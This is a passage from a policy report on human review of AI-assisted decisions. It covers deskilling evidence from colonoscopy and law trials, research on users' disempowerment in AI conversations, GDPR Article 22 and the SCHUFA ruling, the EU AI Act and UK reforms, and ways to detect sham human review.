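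The examinations with AI add to the doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, which is also below the 28.4% they had managed without AI a few months earlier. The doctors may have become less attentive on AI days too, or something about the patients or the workload may have lowered detection on every kind of day. (The number of advanced adenomas per examination, which matter more for cancer, hardly changed.)

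### What happened when Norwegian clinics removed the AI

A later Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after the clinics had taken it away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

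| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI clearly helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's performance changed significantly between the first phase and the last, so the trial found no lasting gain or loss of skill. But it couldn't rule out a moderate loss. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two.

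Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The Polish doctors may therefore have fallen into a habit that wears off once the AI is gone. This would be good news for an institution that wants to reverse a delegation, but less so for one that keeps the AI and relies on people to catch its mistakes, because its reviewers, like the Polish doctors, would still be using AI.

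Another study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that doctors' unaided detection did not decline over three years of AI use. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a "reassuring signal". But doctors tend to improve with three years of practice, which could hide some loss of skill from using AI.

### Law students who had to work without AI

Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz ran a randomised trial with about 100 second- and third-year law students at the University of Minnesota. According to Midwest Frontier AI, the trial compared students who used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start with students who used it only for final editing. Schwarcz says in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that students who used AI early did better later, even after the researchers took it away.

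The skill loss premise predicts the opposite. The AI may have helped students understand the legal materials well enough to apply them alone. But understanding one set of materials better doesn't necessarily make them better lawyers, and the trial didn't follow them through years of practice.

Using AI to revise finished work seems riskier. Based on the study, the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas warns that an AI's answer may contain only real citations and still exaggerate what a case decided or omit an inconvenient one. A lawyer who checks only whether the cases exist will miss these problems.

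### When a loss of skill would outweigh the gain

For a rough comparison of gain and loss in the debt cases, suppose a court uses the assistant for 95% of its cases and staff handle the other 5% without it. If the assistant raises accuracy from 88% to 94% in the cases where it is used, the court's overall accuracy rises by 5.7 percentage points. Even if staff lost so much skill that they got every unaided case wrong, the court would lose only 4.4 points. So occasional days without AI are a weak reason to worry about skill loss.

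The more serious danger is that the assistant becomes unreliable while people keep using it. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* tested leading models on Indian law and found that they handled established contract principles well but struggled with recent changes, such as the 2018 amendments to a statute on contract remedies. Their rate of confident errors on these changes reached as high as 31.7%. If the assistant in the debt court made that many mistakes after a reform, the staff would have to know the new rule well enough to notice, which is the main reason their unaided accuracy matters.

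### Handing over personal judgments

None of these trials measured whether people keep making their own judgments about what ought to happen. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic did look for people failing to do so. They consider people disempowered in a situation to the extent that they have false beliefs about it, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Because a transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, the researchers mostly rated a conversation's potential to cause these things. They used a language model to produce the ratings, which were usually close to those of human checkers.

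The potential for moderate or severe disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those on software development. Signs of actual harm were much rarer. In 0.048% of all conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, and in 0.018%, a user had acted against their own values. Some had sent messages the AI wrote and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgment, but one would be hard to detect, because a person who has adopted an AI's values may not regret acting on them.

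Users rated the riskier conversations higher, but the ratings don't measure whether they would still approve a month later or had become less able to decide alone. The ratings also came only from people who chose to give feedback. Still, the higher ratings for riskier conversations are a good reason not to use satisfaction surveys to check whether an institution's staff or clients are keeping their independence.

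### Months of evidence about careers

The studies are short compared with the careers that the argument is about:

| People studied | Number | Time or work with AI | Tested without AI afterwards? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law students on debt cases | 66 | part of a four-hour session | no |
| Pakistani judges | 1,559 | about three months before the follow-up survey | no |
| Polish doctors | 19 | about three months | yes, while they still used AI on other days |
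| Norwegian doctors | 13 | 69 to 312 examinations each | yes, after the AI was gone |
| Minnesota law students | about 100 | one experiment | yes |

(The numbers for the debt cases and the Pakistani courts include people who had no AI.)

A slow loss of skill would be very hard to detect in studies this short. If a doctor's unaided detection rate fell by half a percentage point a year, it would drop ten points in 20 years but only about an eighth of a point in three months. The Polish study had a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way. The short studies neither rule out such a decline nor provide evidence of one.

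An institution can also lose a skill without any individual losing it. Suppose a tribunal has 60 members who each serve for 30 years, so two leave and two join every year. If it starts using AI drafts today, in 15 years half its members will never have decided a case there without one. Researchers who tested the same members every year might find no decline, because the older members kept their skill and the newer ones never had it.

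Direct evidence about beginners is mildly encouraging. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors showed no measurable loss of skill, and the Minnesota students seemed to learn from early use. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI did better in later independent colonoscopies, but they studied only six doctors. The colonoscopy results also may not apply to work such as legal drafting, because a colonoscopy trainee using AI still holds the instrument and looks at every part of the bowel, while a junior lawyer whose firm gets its first drafts from a model may never write one.

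Yao (2026) argues in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* that a task can become unnecessary even though practicing it still teaches something important. Few people need to draft a routine denial letter by hand, but a new claims handler who drafts fifty of them learns which facts tend to change the answer. Yao's argument is conceptual and has no data behind it, but it explains why an institution might miss the loss, since the letters keep getting better while fewer people can explain why they are right.

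Keeping beginners away from AI altogether would also put them at a disadvantage. David Kemp, who teaches generative AI at Rutgers Law School, argues in Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* that interns should learn when to use it and when not to. That seems sensible, although knowing when not to use it probably takes some of the judgment that interns used to develop by doing the work themselves.

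A large tribunal could test whether regular work without AI improves its recruits' skill and vigilance. It could randomly assign half of them to decide one case in five without AI, or five a month for a recruit with 25 cases. Each year, it could give all the recruits the same unaided cases and planted errors. If the half who practiced without AI were no better than the others at catching errors after five years, the tribunal could drop the practice and save the time.

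## Europe's right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, limits organisations' freedom to leave people out of decisions. It gives individuals a right not to be subject to certain decisions that a machine makes alone. The GDPR has applied since 2018, but the idea is much older. A French law of 1978 barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile.

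### What "solely" leaves out

Article 22 applies to a decision about a person that is "based solely on automated processing" and has legal effects or affects the person "similarly significantly". Stopping someone's benefits has a legal effect. The automatic refusal of an online loan application is one of the GDPR's own examples of a covered decision. A film recommendation is too trivial to count. Only individuals have the right, so the tea company and the bottle maker couldn't have used it against each other.

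Most of the difficulty with Article 22 is in the word "solely". The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, describes a solely automated process as one that excludes all human influence. Its guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, covers the UK's older version of the rule. Read literally, this definition would let an insurer avoid Article 22 by having a handler approve 80 recommendations a day.

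In 2018 the EU's data protection authorities advised that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement, and that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in a case about Uber, which had cut drivers off from its app for alleged fraud. The court ruled that Uber hadn't shown that its employees' part in those decisions was much more than symbolic.

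Even a solely automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. The organisation must then let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

Suppose an insurer's software denies the burst-pipe claim and no employee sees it. The insurer would argue that automation was necessary to perform the insurance contract. If a court agreed, the homeowner would only have a right to request a human decision after the software had denied the claim, which doesn't help someone who accepts the denial.

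The hospital letter makes this claim odder. It is health data, and Article 22 forbids basing even a permitted automated decision on health data without explicit consent or a substantial public interest set out in law. An insurer that wants to automate therefore has a reason to keep such letters away from its software, although the letter is the homeowner's best argument. (It could also send every claim with a medical letter to a person, which would be a good result.)

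### The credit score that counted as a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender turned down a woman known in court as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and delete some entries. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

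By that account, nobody owed OQ an explanation. SCHUFA hadn't made the decision, and the lender that made it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. If an employee of the lender also signed the refusal, Article 22 might not apply to either company.

The EU's highest court closed this gap in December 2023. The reasoning in the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) runs as follows:

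1. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but its preamble uses the word broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
2. Software alone produces the score, so the score is solely automated.
3. According to the German court that referred the case, a bank refuses a loan in almost all cases if the score is too low. The score therefore affects the applicant significantly.
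4. If a lender "draws strongly" on a score, then producing the score is itself an automated decision. It is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies, whether or not the applicant objects.

The second step deals with nominal human approval. The judges asked whether a person had helped produce the score, rather than whether one had signed the bank's letter. The score is therefore still automated if a bank employee reviews it afterwards and nearly always follows it. The review does matter if the employee often departs from the score, because the score then no longer determines what happens to the applicant.

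### How strongly is "strongly"?

The ruling gives no figure for how closely a lender must follow a score for the ruling to apply, and how closely a lender appears to follow it can depend on which applicants are counted. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and 100 score below the bank's cutoff. The bank refuses 97 of those 100, and also refuses 300 of the other 900 for reasons such as an unstable job. The bank can truthfully report that its decisions differ from the score in about 30% of cases. But an applicant below the cutoff has a 97% chance of refusal, which is the figure that matters under the Court's third step.

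Even 97% doesn't prove that the employees defer to the score. They might have refused the same people without seeing it, just as the judge in Dane County usually matched recommendations the clerks had withheld. The Court didn't have to address this because it relied on the German court's description of how banks use the score (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Another court could hear better evidence and reach a different conclusion about another lender.

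It is also unclear how far the ruling applies within a single organisation. Part of the Court's reasoning was that splitting the work between two companies left the applicant without an explanation from either. An insurer that runs its own model also makes the final decision, so that gap doesn't arise. The rest of the reasoning still fits, because if a claims handler approves nearly every recommendation to deny, the recommendation decides the claim about as surely as SCHUFA's score decided the loan.

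The Court also left the judges in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law validly authorised the scoring, which they seriously doubted. If the law did, SCHUFA could continue scoring with safeguards, including human intervention. That would help an applicant whose file contained a mistake, but a SCHUFA employee can only correct a score, not grant a loan.

### An explanation that someone can use

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that the agency had failed to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The parties then disputed what the agency had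 to tell her.

According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because hardly anyone could understand it. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which weighs her interests against the agency's. According to Mondaq, the agency must also explain any mismatch between the profile it used and the one it reported to her.

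A language model can't easily meet this standard just by writing an explanation, because the explanation may not describe what produced its answer. But an insurer can rerun the homeowner's claim with one fact changed. If the model approves the claim when it is reported on day 30 and denies it when it is reported on day 41, the missed deadline caused the denial. If adding the hospital letter doesn't change the result, the homeowner learns that the letter did not affect the decision.

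With an explanation like that, the homeowner knows what to dispute. But it doesn't show that the insurer was right to enforce the deadline, and someone still has to respond if the homeowner objects to that.

### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts most of its duties on the organisations that build and use AI. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that help a court research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Similar systems used in alternative dispute resolution are also included, so a European version of the American Arbitration Association's drafting system would probably count as high-risk.

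Under the EU's AI Act, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the system's output. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These conditions are sensible, but the act sets no minimum for the time reviewers spend on a case or the share of errors they catch. Awareness of automation bias is also weak protection, since doctors trained in AI literacy still followed a model's wrong advice.

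The act's preamble adds that final decision-making in courts must remain a "human-driven activity", much as Colombia's Constitutional Court had ruled. The act also gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in many high-risk decisions, even if a person made the final decision.

Some of this report's cases would fall outside the list. The list covers AI that public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits, but the act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A European Robodebt would therefore not qualify, though Article 22 might still apply to it. For private insurance, the list covers only risk assessment and pricing in life and health policies, so it excludes software that handles a claim for a ruined kitchen floor.

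A developer can also argue that a listed system isn't high-risk because it doesn't materially influence decisions, for instance because it performs only a preparatory task. The preamble's examples include indexing, searching and translating documents, on the assumption that these tasks have very little effect on the assessment that follows. That assumption is doubtful even for search, which can miss something like the photographed hospital letter, and summarizing documents would be riskier still.

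Another ground for exemption covers software that detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, provided that it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. A European developer might try to claim this exemption for a deviation alert like China's. The exemption should not apply if the judge sees the alert before finishing the judgment, or if the software profiles defendants, because systems that profile people never qualify. The European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification around the time the amended act came out, according to Paul, Weiss, so the boundaries may become clearer.

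### What has changed since 2025

None of the high-risk duties binds a court yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed them. The National Law Review reports that the start date for stand-alone systems, including those that courts use, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Commission's original proposal for the omnibus did not change the wording of the oversight duty, and the main changes that Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes concern deadlines, new prohibitions, bias detection and enforcement.

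In November 2025 the Commission proposed a separate omnibus that would amend the GDPR, turning Article 22 from a prohibition with exceptions into something closer to a list of conditions for automating decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected. The EU's data protection bodies also wanted the change clarified, according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*. National governments, which negotiate through the Council, then seemed to drop the restructuring in their first draft, as EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) noted with approval.

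A smaller change could matter more to the homeowner. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, would allow an automated decision to count as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would take away the homeowner's best reply to the insurer, that handlers settled such claims well for decades. The Council agreed its negotiating position in October, and Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the European Parliament should have one in February. Until the two agree on a text, Article 22 remains unchanged.

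The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its version. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles:

| | EU | UK since the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated decisions using ordinary data | prohibited unless a contract, a law or explicit consent allows them | generally allowed, with safeguards |
| Automated decisions using health or other sensitive data | allowed only in narrow cases | allowed only in narrow cases |
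| Test for "solely automated" | not defined in the text | no "meaningful human involvement" |
| Afterwards | human intervention and a right to contest | the same, plus a duty to tell people about the decision |

The British rule forbids less than the EU's but deals more explicitly with nominal review. An employee who clicks "approve" without thinking doesn't make a decision human, and anyone assessing the employee's involvement must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. But ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement, so a future government could lower the standard. British courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but don't have to follow it.

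The UK's approach may also make companies more honest about which decisions they automate. A British insurer that can lawfully automate ordinary claims has less reason to hire people to pretend to decide them. However, fewer people will get a human decision without asking for it.

### The case against relying on reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies ask. The requirement then does harm by reassuring officials and the public about tools they might otherwise have rejected. When a tool fails, blame tends to fall on the employee who was supposed to catch the mistake rather than on whoever bought the tool.

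A related argument is that a judge assisted by AI isn't clearly safer than a court that leaves the decision entirely to AI. People tend to assume that a machine reasons as they do, so they look for the mistakes a person would make. They are also worst at catching errors in tasks they do badly themselves, which are often the tasks they want help with. Lawmakers may also accept a weaker tool because they expect the judge to make up for its faults.

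That could backfire. Suppose a regulator would let software decide 1,000 cases alone only if it got no more than 30 wrong. The regulator approves a tool that gets 100 wrong, on the condition that a person checks every case, because it expects reviewers to catch 70 of the errors. If they catch only 20, then 80 wrong decisions stand, more than twice as many as the regulator would have accepted from software working alone.

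One proposed remedy is to have either a person or a machine do each task completely. This works for transcribing a hearing, which a machine can do without affecting the judge's reasoning. It doesn't work for summaries, because choosing what to leave out is part of judging the case. Under a strict division, the judge would still have to do the reading, which is much of the work that courts hope to save.

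Green would require a government agency to publish a justification before using a tool, with evidence that the tool suits the decision and that the planned form of human oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. This would be a real improvement on merely promising that a person will check. But the agency would write the justification itself, so, as with Robodebt, someone outside the agency would need to check it.

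Defenders of human review can also point out that reviewers don't always perform as badly as Green's argument suggests. The law students who checked debt cases caught most of their assistant's mistakes, although they were fresh and had plenty of time. Removing the reviewer also doesn't guarantee a better tool, since a government that wants to save money could approve a weak one and abolish the check.

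Even if the evidence on error rates is discouraging, there is another reason to keep a person involved. A test on thousands of past claims can show that a tool is usually right, but not that it was right about this homeowner, whose circumstances may not have appeared in the test. Someone has to be able to hear the homeowner's objection and change the result. This is a stronger argument for giving people a reviewer with that power when they object than for making an employee glance at every file.

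### How to tell whether anyone reviewed the case

Laws on human review mostly describe who the reviewer should be and what they should consider, as the American statutes on clinicians do. Whether review took place is easier to judge from records of what the reviewer did:

| Sign | What the records would show | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | enough minutes to read the main documents, and more for difficult files | a file can stay open while the reviewer does something else |
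| Access to the record | the reviewer opened the original documents as well as the summary | opening a document isn't reading it |
| Authority to depart | reviewers can reverse a recommendation without permission or a worse appraisal | they may never use the power |
| Rate of changes | some changes alter who wins | a good tool needs few changes, and reviewers can spoil correct answers |
| Reasons | the reviewer's own words answer the person's best argument | a model can write those too |

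Some of these are more useful for detecting a sham review than for proving a real one. An employee who spends 1.2 seconds on a 55-page file has not read it, but one who keeps it open for 20 minutes may still have skipped the important page. The rate at which reviewers change recommendations is the easiest to misuse. If a regulator required them to change at least 5%, they could meet the target by rewording letters or overturning correct decisions. It is safer to investigate an unusually low rate, using planted errors, than to set a minimum.

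Courts need the same records to decide whether a lender draws strongly on a score. The applicant doesn't have them, but the lender can keep them, and the GDPR already makes organisations responsible for showing that they comply with its basic principles. If a bank says that its employees decide for themselves, it should have to produce files that show them doing so.
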